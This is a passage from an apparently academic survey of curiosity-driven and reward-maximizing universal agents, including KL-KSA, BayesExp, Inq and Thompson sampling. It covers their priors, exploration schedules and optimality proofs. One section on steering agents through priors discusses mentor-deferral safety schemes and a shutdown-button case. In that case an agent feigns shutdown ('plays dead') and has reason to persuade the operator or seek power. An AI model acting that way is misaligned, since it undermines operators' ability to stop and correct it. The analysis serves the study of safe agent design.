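Part of the prior can survive even if two environments differ forever. Suppose the lamp lights with probability 1/2 on every pull in $\nu_1$, and with probability $1/2 + 1/2^{n+1}$ on the $n$th pull in $\nu_2$. These probabilities converge so fast that even infinitely many pulls provide only limited evidence. If the lamp lit every time, the odds of $\nu_2$ would rise by a factor of only 2.4, and if it never lit, they would fall by a factor of only 3.5. An agent that began at 1,000 to 1 for either environment would therefore never drop below 280 to 1. Its predictions still become accurate, because the two environments soon predict almost the same thing.

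### Environments outside the class

No evidence can raise a prior weight of zero, so Leike describes a hypothesis with that weight as refuted from the beginning. If that hypothesis is true, the agent may settle on a false alternative and stop exploring.

Suppose the lamp lights on 60% of pulls, but the class contains only $\nu_1$, where it lights on 90%, and $\nu_2$, where it lights on 30%. After 100 pulls with 60 flashes, an agent that started with equal weights favors $\nu_2$ by about 150,000 to 1. It predicts light with probability 0.30 and will keep doing so even though the lamp lights twice as often. The expected information gain of another pull has fallen below 0.00001 bits, so by this measure the lamp is fully explored. Expected information gain measures only how much the agent can still learn about which member of its class is true, so it can be low even when every member is wrong.

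A class of deterministic environments fails more abruptly. If the agent believes that the lamp either always lights or never does, but the lamp alternates, two pulls rule out both environments. The mixture gave the second percept a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule divides by zero.

An agent can learn the true environment if its class contains it, but this condition is slightly stronger than necessary. Strong merging requires only that the mixture give positive probability to every event that has positive probability in the true environment. In an example adapted from Leike, the lamp lights with probability 2/3 until the first time it stays dark, and with probability 1/2 from then on. An agent whose class contains only a lamp that lights with probability 1/2 on every pull will still come to predict correctly, because the true lamp is bound to stay dark at some point, and the two lamps are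 identical afterward.

### Questions that an irreversible action closes

An agent keeps its opinions about any part of the world that its history has closed off. Suppose there are two rooms, each containing a card marked 0 or 1, and entering either room locks the other forever. Agent A thinks the left card is equally likely to show 0 or 1, but gives 9 to 1 odds that the right card shows 1. It expects to learn 1 bit in the left room and 0.47 bits in the right one, so it goes left, and its odds on the right card stay at 9 to 1. Agent B has the same opinions with the cards swapped, so it goes right. Each agent checks the card it is less sure about, so its firmer opinion about the other card survives.

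From then on, both agents correctly predict everything that can still happen to them. Accurate prediction is therefore not the same as knowledge. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau said that an agent that sought only to predict all possible futures might jump into a trap where every observation was the same, and would then predict perfectly. A knowledge-seeking agent avoids such traps, but exploring some branches may close off others. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* describes the extreme case, in which exploring destroys the agent.

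### The order and speed of exploration

A true environment with a prior weight of $2^{-100}$ starts 90 bits behind a rival with a weight of $2^{-10}$, and each bit of evidence for it doubles its odds against the rival. It catches up faster when the two environments differ more. If the lamp lights on 90% of pulls and the rival predicts 30%, each pull supplies 1.15 bits on average, so catching up takes about 79 pulls. If the true chance is 50% and the rival predicts 51%, it takes about 312,000 pulls. Leike shows that in a deterministic environment, each wrong prediction at least doubles the weight of the truth, so the agent can make at most 10 wrong predictions if that weight began at $2^{-10}$, and at most 100 if it began at $2^{-100}$.

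These figures assume that the evidence keeps arriving. An agent that chooses its own tests may also put off the relevant one. Suppose that a single harmless test would settle whether an unlikely hypothesis is true, and that the agent has other questions whose expected gains shrink from step to step. It takes the largest gain first:

| Weight of the hypothesis | Expected gain of the test | Steps before the test if other gains are $1/2^k$ | Steps before the test if other gains are $1/k^2$ |
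|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{-10}$ | 0.011 bits | 6 | 9 |
| $2^{-100}$ | $8 \times 10^{-29}$ bits | 93 | about 110 trillion |

Changing the prior weight can move a test from the agent's first minute of operation to a time it will never reach in practice. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* proves a bound on Inq's exploration that allows such delays because, like the bound for KL-KSA, it is proportional to $1/w(\mu)$.

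### Can a designer steer the agent through its prior?

A reward maximizer's prior can control its behavior almost completely. Leike and Hutter use their dogmatic prior to show that, for any computable policy, some universal prior makes AIXI earn almost exactly as much as that policy would in every environment. They present this as a defect of AIXI, but a designer could use the same construction to build a chosen policy into the agent's prior.

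A later paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen, 2020), uses pessimistic beliefs for safety. Its agent considers a set of world models and maximizes its expected reward in the worst of them. One parameter controls the size of this set. Under an assumption about the model class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an "unprecedented event", even if its designers could not have said in advance which events worried them. Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent sometimes hands control to a mentor, who may be a human. The probability of this goes to zero, and the agent's value eventually approaches or exceeds the mentor's.

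Ebtekar and Cohen get a similar effect from the prior alone. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior allows for a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is large. Once the agent is used to high rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and much to lose. If it gives probability $p$ to receiving $-L$ forever, its expected value is at most $1 - (L+1)p$. A mentor takes over whenever this value falls to $-1$ or below, so with $L = 999$, the mentor takes over if $p$ is at least 0.2%.

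For any simple event that has not happened yet, the universal prior includes environments that match the whole history so far but give a reward of $-L$ from the moment the event occurs. The agent's experience therefore provides no evidence against these environments until the event happens. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if $L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$, the reward-maximizing part of the agent never causes an event $E$ before a mentor has done so. Here $K(E)$ is the length of the shortest program that recognizes the event, and $C$ is a constant.

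The fear fades with precedent. The reward-maximizing part can cause the $n$th occurrence only if

$$n\log_2^2(n+1) > L/2^{K(E)+C}$$

With $L = 2^{30}$ and $K(E) + C = 20$, the mentors must have caused the event at least 37 times already. The method also blocks harmless new events, including any success the mentors could not achieve themselves. And the agent might build a successor that lacks the restriction.

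This control lasts because the agent leaves exploration to its mentors. The following claims about knowledge-seeking agents are inferences from their utility and the convergence theorem. If the designer makes KL-KSA almost sure that an action brings terrible rewards, the remaining doubt gives the agent a reason to test the action. A strong belief that the action would end all learning only delays the test. To control how long the delay lasts, the designer would have to know how many other questions the agent will find and how quickly it will answer them.

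Certainty lasts longer, but it can keep the agent from correcting a mistake. Suppose the designer excludes every environment in which a red button has any effect. Pressing the button then has no expected information gain, so the agent has no reason to press it. Now suppose the button actually switches off a lamp, and the agent watches a person press it ten times. If the lamp fails at random 1% of the time in every environment in the class, the agent has seen ten failures in a row, which had a probability of $10^{-20}$ under its prior. It still has no other explanation, so it predicts a 1% chance of failure on the eleventh press.

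The designer must also exclude near copies. Removing a single environment $\nu$ from the class of all computable environments has much the same effect as giving it a low weight, because the class still contains environments that behave exactly like $\nu$ for a billion steps and then do something else. Specifying when the change happens takes only about 40 extra bits. With enough evidence, the agent will therefore spend most of those billion steps predicting as if $\nu$ were true, and copies that change later can take over after that.

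Ebtekar and Cohen discuss a related problem with a shutdown button. A designer might program an agent to plan as if the button did nothing, so that the agent would make no effort to protect it. They call this a "warped version of reality". The agent may still learn that its operator expects the button to work and will scrap a machine that ignores it. It then has a reason to "play dead" when the operator presses the button. Because it would lose reward by playing dead, it also has a reason to persuade the operator or gain power over the situation. The agent's true beliefs about the operator therefore undo much of the effect of its false belief about the button, even though that false belief remains.

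### Exploration potential

Information gain counts every difference between environments, whether or not it affects reward. Leike (2016), in *Exploration Potential*, proposes a measure of the exploration that a reward maximizer still needs. For a Bayesian agent it is

$$\text{EP}(h) = \sum_{\nu \in M} w(\nu \mid h)\,\Big|V^{\pi^*_\nu}_\nu(h) - V^{\pi^*_\nu}_\xi(h)\Big|$$

where $\pi^*_\nu$ is the best policy for environment $\nu$. For each environment, the agent compares what this policy would earn there with what it currently expects the policy to earn. It then averages the differences by its current weights. The result lies between 0 and 1, and the agent can calculate it without knowing the true environment.

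The earlier agent can rely on a reward of 0.5 per step from $\alpha$ and is 99% sure that $\beta$ gives 0 forever rather than 1. In the bad environment the best policy is $\alpha$, whose value the agent already knows. In the good environment the best policy is $\beta$, which would earn 1, but the agent expects only 0.01 from it. The exploration potential is therefore the good environment's probability times this gap, or 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. If $\beta$ gave only 0.4 in the good environment, testing it would still yield 0.081 bits, but the exploration potential would be zero because $\alpha$ would be best in both environments. The color of the sealed ball also contributes nothing to the exploration potential.

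Leike proves that the value an agent loses by exploiting its current beliefs is at most

$$\text{(error about its own policy)} + \frac{\text{EP}(h)}{w(\mu \mid h)}$$

The agent's error about its own policy goes to zero without special exploration, so an agent can become asymptotically optimal by exploring until its exploration potential approaches zero and then gradually switching to exploitation. Conversely, the exploration potential of any asymptotically optimal agent goes to zero if, in each environment, every policy whose value approaches the best value also comes to act like the best policy.

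The denominator makes the result depend on the prior again. If the agent gives the good environment a weight of one in a million, its exploration potential is about 0.000001, yet it still loses half of the achievable reward by staying with $\alpha$. If a designer let the agent stop exploring once its exploration potential fell below 0.001, it would stop immediately and keep choosing $\alpha$.

The two measures also lead to different behavior when all the options are safe. Leike describes three slot machines with average payoffs of 0.6, 0.5 and −1 and equally noisy results. An agent that seeks information about the environment keeps playing the third machine, because learning its exact average payoff is as informative as learning any other machine's. An agent guided by exploration potential concentrates on the first two, since only they could plausibly be the best.

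Leike tested an algorithm called MinEP, which always picks the action expected to reduce exploration potential the most, on four machines that paid out with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. After 10,000 steps, MinEP had lost less reward than UCB1, a standard algorithm that favors machines it has tried less often. It did not beat Thompson sampling, and Leike warns that MinEP is generally a poor way to earn reward in more complex environments.

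## Inq and BayesExp: reward maximizers that explore for information

The simplest way to combine exploration with reward is to act as KL-KSA until some step $T$ and maximize reward from then on. KL-KSA's predictions become accurate for every policy, so if $T$ is late enough, the reward maximizer will choose almost perfectly. But Leike points out that the required $T$ depends on the true environment, which the agent does not know. The environment may also change after step $T$, when the agent is no longer exploring.

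BayesExp and Inq do not set a time in advance to stop exploring. They maximize reward under their current beliefs most of the time and use expected information gain to decide when to explore. BayesExp explores in uninterrupted bursts, while Inq decides at random at each step whether to explore, which gives Inq the stronger guarantee.

### BayesExp explores in bursts

Tor Lattimore defined BayesExp in his 2013 doctoral thesis. In 2011, he and Hutter had designed a predecessor for deterministic computable environments. This earlier agent keeps a list of environments and follows the best policy for the first one that fits its history. At each step $n$, it also has a probability of $1/n$ of starting a burst of $\log n$ random actions. By step one million, it has started about 14 bursts and spent roughly 100 steps on them. The bursts become rare enough that the average reward lost to them goes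 to zero, and long enough to cover any fixed horizon. This makes the agent weakly asymptotically optimal under geometric discounting. However, random actions rarely complete a particular long plan.

BayesExp replaces the random actions with the policy of KL-KSA, and the random schedule with a threshold $\varepsilon_t$ that shrinks toward zero. At step $t$ it does the following:

1. It computes its effective horizon $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$.
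2. It computes the highest expected information gain that any policy could achieve over that many steps.
3. If this gain is above $\varepsilon_t$, it follows the information-seeking policy for the whole effective horizon.
4. If not, it takes one action from the policy that maximizes expected reward under $\xi$. In either case it then starts again.

A burst of exploration lasts a full effective horizon because a large reward may lie at the end of a long path with no earlier rewards. Rewards beyond the horizon hardly affect the agent's value, so the agent can leave them untested for now.

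In the earlier example, an agent can choose between a safe action $\alpha$ and an irreversible action $\beta$, and is 99% sure that $\beta$ leads to zero reward forever. AIXI never tries $\beta$. BayesExp expects to gain 0.081 bits from it, so with a threshold of $\varepsilon_t = 1/\sqrt{t}$, it tries $\beta$ at step 154. If it gave the good outcome a probability of only one in a million, it would wait about 2.2 billion steps.

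### How much of its time BayesExp spends exploring

The threshold must shrink slowly, as a short derivation shows. Every burst that BayesExp starts by step $T$ has an expected gain above $\varepsilon_T$, since earlier thresholds were higher. All the gains together cannot exceed the entropy of the prior in expectation, so the expected number of bursts is at most $\text{Ent}(w)/\varepsilon_T$. Each burst lasts at most $H_T(\varepsilon_T)$ steps if the horizon never shrinks. The expected number of exploring steps is therefore at most

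$$\text{Ent}(w)\,\frac{H_T(\varepsilon_T)}{\varepsilon_T}$$

The table shows this limit for each bit of prior entropy, with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon_t = 1/\sqrt{t}$.

| Step $T$ | Threshold | Length of a burst | Maximum expected number of bursts | Maximum share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 0.01 | 44 | 100 | 44% |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 66 | 1,000 | 6.6% |
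| 100 million | 0.0001 | 88 | 10,000 | 0.88% |
| 10 billion | 0.00001 | 110 | 100,000 | 0.11% |

These are expectations under the agent's own beliefs. In the true environment, the limits may be up to $1/w(\mu)$ times higher, but the share still goes to zero. With a threshold of $1/t$, the calculation would allow $T$ bursts by step $T$, which is no useful limit.

Lattimore's theorem, which Leike restates, shows that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in every environment in its class if $H_t(\varepsilon_t)/\varepsilon_t$ grows more slowly than $t$. Between bursts of exploration, no policy has an expected information gain above the threshold $\varepsilon_t$. As the threshold goes to zero, the agent's predictions become accurate for every policy, and the policy it estimates to be best is close to the best one. A designer can always find a threshold that meets the theorem's condition if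 the effective horizon grows more slowly than $t$.

A burst covers all but a fraction $\varepsilon_t$ of the discounted future, so if exploring yields no reward, the agent's value at the start of a burst is close to zero. This may happen infinitely often. The average loss goes to zero because bursts take up a shrinking share of the agent's time steps, but the loss at a particular step may still be large.

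*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) studies a similar combination of a Bayes-optimal policy and an exploring one. It derives sample-complexity bounds, which limit how many steps the agent spends far from optimal. The algorithm also adapts when the environment is easier than the worst case.

### Thompson sampling as a rival

Thompson sampling explores without computing information gain. It draws a random environment, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that the expected gap $V^*_\mu - V^\pi_\mu$ between the best achievable value and the value of the agent's policy goes to zero. This property is called asymptotic optimality in mean.

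Thompson sampling tests only policies that would be optimal in some environment it considers plausible, so it may never learn what other policies would lead to. BayesExp explores the whole class. Focusing on reward can save effort, but Thompson sampling may also test too much. Leike and colleagues give an example with a row of slot machines. The first is known to pay almost the maximum, one of the other $n$ machines pays slightly more, and the rest pay nothing. A Bayes-optimal agent stays with the first machine. Thompson sampling always draws an environment in which some other machine is best, so with $n = 100$ it tries about 50 machines before it finds the best one.

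Leike and colleagues also show that Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal. In their example, the agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0.5 per step or take a path that may lead to a higher reward. The path gives no reward for its first two steps. In the true environment it never leads to a higher reward, but the agent can never rule out that it has recently started to, so it tries the path again and again. After one step on the path, the agent would do best to turn back. With $\gamma = 0.9$, turning back has a value of 0.45. But under Thompson sampling the agent acts on its sampled environment for a whole effective horizon, so it continues, which has a value of at most 0.405. This loss of at least 0.045 recurs forever, although it becomes less and less likely at any given step.

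The three forms of asymptotic optimality differ in which mistakes they tolerate:

| Form | Requirement | Agent | Condition on the effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | The average loss up to step $t$ goes to 0 with probability 1 | BayesExp | Must grow more slowly than $t$ |
| In mean | The expected loss at step $t$ goes to 0 | Thompson sampling | None |
| Strong | The loss at step $t$ goes to 0 with probability 1 | Inq | Must stay bounded |

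Strong optimality implies both weak optimality and optimality in mean, but neither of those implies the other. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* lists Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, but Leike and colleagues proved only optimality in mean and left the weak form open. In 2016 they also called it an open question whether any randomized policy could be strongly optimal. The proof that Inq is strongly optimal answered that question three years later.

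### How Inq chooses an action

Inq is short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter designed it for environments that keep producing new situations. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* gives the example of a chatbot, whose conversation partner never returns to the same state. An agent cannot learn such an environment by visiting every state many times.

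Inq explores by following expeditions, the $m$-step plans that maximize expected information gain. At every step, it considers expeditions of all lengths $m = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, including those it could have begun earlier. The $m$-$k$ expedition is the best $m$-step plan as of $k$ steps ago, where $k$ runs from 0 to $m-1$. The 3-0 expedition starts now, while the 3-2 expedition started two steps ago and has only its last action left.

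Each of these expeditions recommends an action for the current step. Inq then proceeds as follows:

1. It computes a probability $\rho(h, m, k)$ for every expedition.
2. With probability $\rho(h, m, k)$, it takes the action that the $m$-$k$ expedition recommends.
3. With the remaining probability, it takes the action that maximizes expected discounted reward under $\xi$.
4. It observes the percept, updates its weights and repeats the procedure.

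The probability of following an expedition is the smaller of two numbers:

$$\rho(h, m, k) = \min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta\,V_{\text{IG}}(m,k)\right\}$$

Here $V_{\text{IG}}(m,k)$ is the expected information gain of the whole expedition, which Inq calculates from the beliefs it had when the expedition began. The constant $\eta$ sets how strongly Inq responds to a chance to learn. The probability is proportional to the expected gain, up to a cap of $1/(m^2(m+1))$.

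The caps ensure that the probabilities never add up to more than 1. An expedition of length $m$ can have begun at $m$ different times, so all expeditions of that length together have a probability of at most

$$m \cdot \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)} = \frac{1}{m(m+1)} = \frac{1}{m} - \frac{1}{m+1}$$

When we add these up over all $m$, everything cancels except the first term:

$$\Big(1 - \tfrac12\Big) + \Big(\tfrac12 - \tfrac13\Big) + \Big(\tfrac13 - \tfrac14\Big) + \dots = 1$$

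Long expeditions have very low caps. The last column below shows the probability that Inq selects the same $m$-step expedition at all $m$ steps when that expedition's probability is at the cap.

| Length $m$ | Cap for one expedition | Cap for all expeditions of this length | Chance of selecting it $m$ times in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1 in 144 |
| 3 | 1/36 | 1/12 | 1 in 46,656 |
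| 10 | 1/1,100 | 1/110 | 1 in $2.6 \times 10^{30}$ |

Inq may carry out a useful plan more often than you would expect from these numbers, because different expeditions can recommend the same action. In the earlier room with a sensor and a locked drawer, the best two-step expedition is to unlock the drawer and look inside, for a gain of 1 bit. With $\eta = 1$, Inq starts it with probability 1/12. Once the drawer is open, looking inside is both the second step of that expedition, which Inq continues with probability 1/12, and the best one-step expedition, which it starts with probability 1/2. Inq therefore looks inside with probability at least 1/2 + 1/12 = 7/12, and completes the plan in its first two steps with probability at least 1/12 × 7/12 = 7/144, or about 5%, rather than 1/144.

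The example also shows why Inq keeps track of expeditions that began in the past. An agent that makes a new three-step plan at every step can put off unlocking the drawer forever. If Inq has read the sensor as the first step of such a plan, it can continue that plan, whose next step is to unlock the drawer, instead of making a new one. Every expedition therefore has some chance of being completed, which is required for the proof of Inq's optimality.

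In the choice between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the one-step expedition that tries $\beta$ has an expected gain of 0.081 bits. With $\eta = 1$, this expedition alone makes Inq try $\beta$ with a probability of 8.1% at each step, so Inq waits about 12 steps on average, or fewer if other expeditions also include $\beta$. If Inq gave the good outcome a probability of one in a million, the one-step expedition would still make it try $\beta$ with a probability of about 1 in 47,000 at each step. A pessimistic prior therefore makes the test rarer, as it does for Thompson sampling, but does not prevent it.

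### Why Inq does not commit to long expeditions

Inq almost certainly abandons a ten-step expedition after starting it, which keeps its value from dropping sharply at the start of every long expedition. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the next ten steps carry 65% of the discount weight, so committing to a ten-step expedition without reward reduces value by up to 65% of the best achievable value. An agent that completed such expeditions infinitely often could be weakly optimal, like BayesExp, but not strongly optimal.

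Inq avoids this because its value at any step is an average over the random choices it has yet to make. If it has a 1% chance of exploring during the steps that matter, this chance lowers its value by at most 0.01, however much reward the exploration would lose. The same applies in the middle of an expedition. Strong optimality compares Inq's value only with the best it could still achieve from its current position, so losses from steps already taken don't count. The remaining loss is small as long as Inq will probably return to maximizing reward at once.

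Thompson sampling fails in the path example because it cannot turn back. Leike and colleagues expected that drawing a new environment at every step could make it strongly optimal under strong assumptions about discounting, but they did not prove this.

### Why Inq's value converges to the optimum

The proof in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* has four parts.

**The true environment keeps a positive weight.** In the true environment, the expected value of $1/w(\mu \mid h)$ after the next percept equals its current value. In the lamp box, suppose the true lamp lights on 90% of pulls and the agent starts with a weight of 0.5 on the truth, so the inverse weight is 2. A flash raises the weight to 0.75 and a dark pull lowers it to 0.125. The expected inverse weight is 0.9 × 1/0.75 + 0.1 × 1/0.125 = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. With probability 1, a nonnegative quantity with this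 property converges to a finite limit, so the weight on the truth cannot approach zero.

**The exploration probabilities go to zero.** Inq starts a new $m$-step expedition with some probability $\rho$. It computes $\rho$ from its beliefs at the start, so $\rho$ stays the same at every step of the expedition, and Inq completes all $m$ steps with probability at least $\rho^m$. The expected information gain from a completed expedition is $V_{\text{IG}}$, which is at least $\rho/\eta$ by the definition of $\rho$. The expected gain over the next $m$ steps is therefore at least $\rho^{m+1}/\eta$.

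Now consider expeditions that start at steps 1, $m+1$, $2m+1$ and so on. They do not overlap, so their expected gains add up to at most the entropy of the prior. There are $m$ such series, one for each possible first step. A move from the agent's beliefs to the true environment adds a factor of at most $1/w(\mu)$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_t \rho(h_t, m, 0)^{m+1}\Big] \le \frac{m\,\eta\,\text{Ent}(w)}{w(\mu)}$$

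where $h_t$ is the history at step $t$. The left side sums the $(m+1)$th powers of the exploration probabilities, not the probabilities themselves. This is enough to show that each probability goes to zero, but it does not limit the total number of times that Inq explores. If the probability of a one-step expedition were $1/t$ at step $t$, for example, the squares would add up to 1.64, but the probabilities would add up to infinity.

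For 8 equally likely environments and $\eta = 1$, the right side is 24 for one-step expeditions, so the expected number of steps at which their probability is at least 0.1 is at most 24/0.1², or 2,400. For three-step expeditions, the right side is 72, so the expected number of steps at which their probability is at least 0.01 is at most 72/0.01⁴, or 7.2 billion. The bound becomes very loose for long expeditions because Inq rarely completes them.

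The total probability of exploring also goes to zero. The caps limit the combined probability of all expeditions of 100 steps or more to 1%. There are finitely many shorter expeditions, and the probability of each goes to zero, so their combined probability does too. The same argument works with 1,000 steps and 0.1%, and so on.

**Predictions become accurate for every plan.** Suppose that, for some $m$-step plan, the agent's probability of some outcome were infinitely often at least 0.1 away from the true probability. At those times, the true environment's predictions would diverge from the mixture's by at least the squared error, which is at least 0.01. The plan's expected information gain would then be at least 0.01 times the true environment's weight. That weight stays above some positive number, so the gain would too, and the best $m$-step expedition would gain at least as much. The probability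 of that expedition would then return to some fixed positive level infinitely often, which contradicts the previous step.

**The value converges.** The agent's predictions for the next $m$ steps are now close to the truth under every policy, where $m$ is large enough that these steps carry nearly all of the discount weight. Every policy therefore has almost the same value under the agent's beliefs as in reality. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest value under those beliefs, so its real value is almost as high as that of the truly best policy.

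Inq follows the Bayes-optimal policy except when it explores. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the next 29 steps carry 95% of the weight. If the probability of exploring stays below 0.001 at each step, Inq follows the Bayes-optimal policy for all 29 steps with a probability of at least 97%. As the probability of exploring goes to zero, the loss from exploring does too.

### Why the impossibility theorem does not apply

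Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments, for any computable discount function. Their proof uses a version of the environments with the actions up and down.

In the first environment, up always gives a reward of ½ and down always gives 0. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop choosing down for long stretches, because each such stretch would lower its value by a fixed amount. With $\gamma = 0.9$, three steps are enough for the proof, so after some step $T$ the policy never chooses down three times in a row. The second environment is the same, except that after step $T$, the third consecutive choice of down gives a reward of 1, and so does every later choice of down. The policy receives the same percepts in both environments, so it makes the same choices and never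 gets the reward of 1. Its value stays at or below ½, while the best policy achieves at least ¾.

The construction needs a definite step $T$ that the second environment can include in its rules. A deterministic policy always has one, because its choices in the first environment are fixed in advance. BayesExp is also deterministic, so the theorem rules out strong optimality for it.

A randomized policy need not have such a step. If an agent decides independently at each step $t$ whether to explore, with probability $1/t$, this probability goes to zero but the agent still explores infinitely often, so no environment can be designed to change only after exploration ends. The agent would explore about 14 times in the first million steps and about 7 more times by step one billion.

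Inq's exploration also depends on what it has yet to learn. Suppose the second environment is the true one and Inq has not yet chosen down three times in a row after step $T$. The two environments have so far predicted the same percepts, so no evidence has favored either, and the true environment keeps a positive weight. The expected information gain from choosing down three times therefore stays above some fixed level, and as long as it does, the probability of a three-step expedition cannot go to zero. Inq may first explore other questions from which it expects to learn more, but it cannot keep learning from those forever. With probability 1, it eventually chooses down three times in a row and finds the reward.

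### The conditions for Inq's guarantee

The theorem requires the true environment to be in the class $M$ with a positive prior weight. The proof also uses a prior with finite entropy, since otherwise the bound on exploration would be infinite. Inq therefore uses the modified universal prior, with weights proportional to $2^{-(1+\varepsilon)K(\nu)}$. The proof still works if a designer replaces the class of all computable environments with a smaller one.

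Inq is not computable for the class of all computable environments, and no computable agent could have the same guarantee. Lattimore and Hutter show this for deterministic policies. If a policy is computable, so is an environment that predicts the policy's next action and gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. The policy always receives 0, although a different policy would receive 1 at every step. A similar environment works against randomized policies. With two actions, it can reward whichever one the policy is less likely to take, which limits the policy to at most about 0.5 per step on average.

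Lattimore and Hutter consider this less serious in practice, because such an environment is built to defeat one policy and is about as complex as that policy. An agent in a world without such an adversary may do much better. For a finite class of environments that a computer can simulate, Inq is computable.

The last condition is a bounded horizon. For every $\varepsilon$, some fixed number of upcoming steps must carry all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining discount weight, however old the agent is. Geometric discounting satisfies this. With a growing horizon, accurate predictions over every fixed number of steps are not enough.

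*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* suggests, without proof, that Inq would not be strongly optimal with an unbounded horizon. It also suggests, more tentatively, that no agent could be in the class of all computable environments. Leike stresses that the earlier negative results for fast-growing horizons apply only to deterministic policies. Thompson sampling, which is randomized, can be optimal in mean even with an unbounded horizon, so a growing horizon does not rule out every form of asymptotic optimality.

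A horizon can also be unbounded but grow more slowly than time. Leike and colleagues give the example of the discount weights $\gamma_t = e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$. At step 10,000, 95% of the remaining weight falls in about the next 600 steps, and at step one million, it falls in about the next 6,000. Under this discounting, BayesExp is weakly optimal and Thompson sampling is optimal in mean, but Inq's proof does not cover this case. Catt repeated both suspicions in 2022 and still listed the strong form as an open question for agents with unbounded horizons.

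## What the agents do when little is left to learn

The guarantees for KL-KSA, BayesExp and Inq all depend on expected information gain going to zero. As this gain declines, KL-KSA keeps collecting information at every step, BayesExp pauses exploration for longer and longer periods, and Inq explores with a falling probability.

### One sensor and three agents

This example again uses a sensor that reports an unknown bit and is right 90% of the time. Each agent starts with equal weights on 0 and 1 and looks one step ahead, so Inq considers only one-step expeditions. At every step, the agent can either read the sensor or take an action that teaches it nothing. For KL-KSA, that action is staying idle. For BayesExp and Inq, it is working for a reward. The table follows from the agents' definitions, with a fixed threshold of 0.05 bits for BayesExp and $\eta = 1$ for Inq.

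| Readings so far, all agreeing | Expected gain of the next reading | KL-KSA | BayesExp | Inq's probability of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.531 bits | reads | reads | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.211 bits | reads | reads | 0.211 |
| 2 | 0.030 bits | reads | works | 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.0035 bits | reads | works | 0.0035 |
| 10 | $7 \times 10^{-10}$ bits | reads | works | $7 \times 10^{-10}$ |

Each agreeing reading multiplies the odds by 9. After a few of them, the expected gain from the next reading is about 2.54 bits times the probability of the less likely value, so it falls by a factor of about 9 per reading. A contrary reading cancels an earlier one, so if the sensor shows 1, 1 and then 0, the expected gain from the next reading is again 0.211 bits.

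### Small gains do not slow KL-KSA down

KL-KSA chooses the policy with the highest expected gain, and the size of that gain has no effect on the choice. For any constant $c > 0$,

$$\arg\max_\pi\, c\,V(\pi) = \arg\max_\pi V(\pi)$$

If the value of every option falls to a thousandth of what it was, the best option stays the same. The agent therefore still prefers a reading that gives less than a billionth of a bit to staying idle, which gives exactly zero.

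Measuring gains in natural units instead of bits multiplies each one by 0.69. This doesn't change how KL-KSA acts, but it lowers Inq's first three probabilities from 0.5, 0.211 and 0.030 to 0.368, 0.146 and 0.021, unless the designer raises $\eta$ to compensate.

In *AIXIjs*, a KL-KSA agent had visited every tile it could reach in a small maze well before step 200. At that step, its beliefs about the tiles were still slightly uneven, so it had a little left to learn and still had an incentive to explore.

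This indifference to scale also lets the prior keep influencing behavior after it has stopped influencing predictions. Suppose two KL-KSA agents are almost certain that both buttons on a box do nothing. The first gives a weight of $2^{-40}$ to the idea that the left button has some effect and $2^{-60}$ to the same idea about the right button. The second reverses these weights. For either button, the two agents' predictions differ by less than one part in a trillion. Yet if they have nothing better to investigate, the first presses the left button and the second presses the right one. The convergence theorem does not rule this out, because it applies only to the agents' predictions.

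### What costs, thresholds and discounting change

To make KL-KSA stop, a designer has to weigh information against something else, such as a penalty for each reading. Suppose the penalty is 0.05 bits. An agent that looks one step ahead then stops after two agreeing readings. An agent that looks further ahead takes a third. The expected gain from that reading alone is less than the penalty, but there is an 11% chance that it will disagree with the first two, which would make further readings worthwhile. This agent stops once it has seen one value three more times than the other. It can expect to gain at most 1 bit in total, so it should not expect to take more than 20 readings.

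The horizon also affects when a threshold stops exploration, because BayesExp compares the threshold with the gain over its whole effective horizon. After two agreeing readings, the next reading is worth 0.030 bits, but the next two together are worth 0.056. With a horizon of two steps and a threshold of 0.05 bits, BayesExp would continue. After a third agreeing reading, the next two would be worth 0.007 bits, and it would stop.

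A fixed threshold leaves some errors uncorrected. An agent that stops after two agreeing readings has a 1.2% chance of being wrong about the bit and never finding out. BayesExp avoids this because its threshold follows an "exploration schedule" (Aslanides and colleagues' term) that falls to zero over time. With a threshold of $1/\sqrt{t}$, BayesExp would take its third reading at about step 1,100.

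Lattimore and colleagues show how a predictor can use expected gain to judge its own accuracy. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the divergence of its prediction from the truth is at every step no more than

$$\frac{\text{expected information gain}}{\delta\,w(\mu)}$$

For the sensor, $w(\mu) = 0.5$. At 90% confidence, a gain of 0.05 bits guarantees only that the error is at most 1 bit, which is almost no guarantee. To guarantee an error below 0.01 bits at the same confidence, the agent must continue until the gain falls below 0.0005 bits, which takes four readings that agree. With a large class, $w(\mu)$ is tiny and usually unknown, so the agent needs a far lower threshold and may not know how low to set it.

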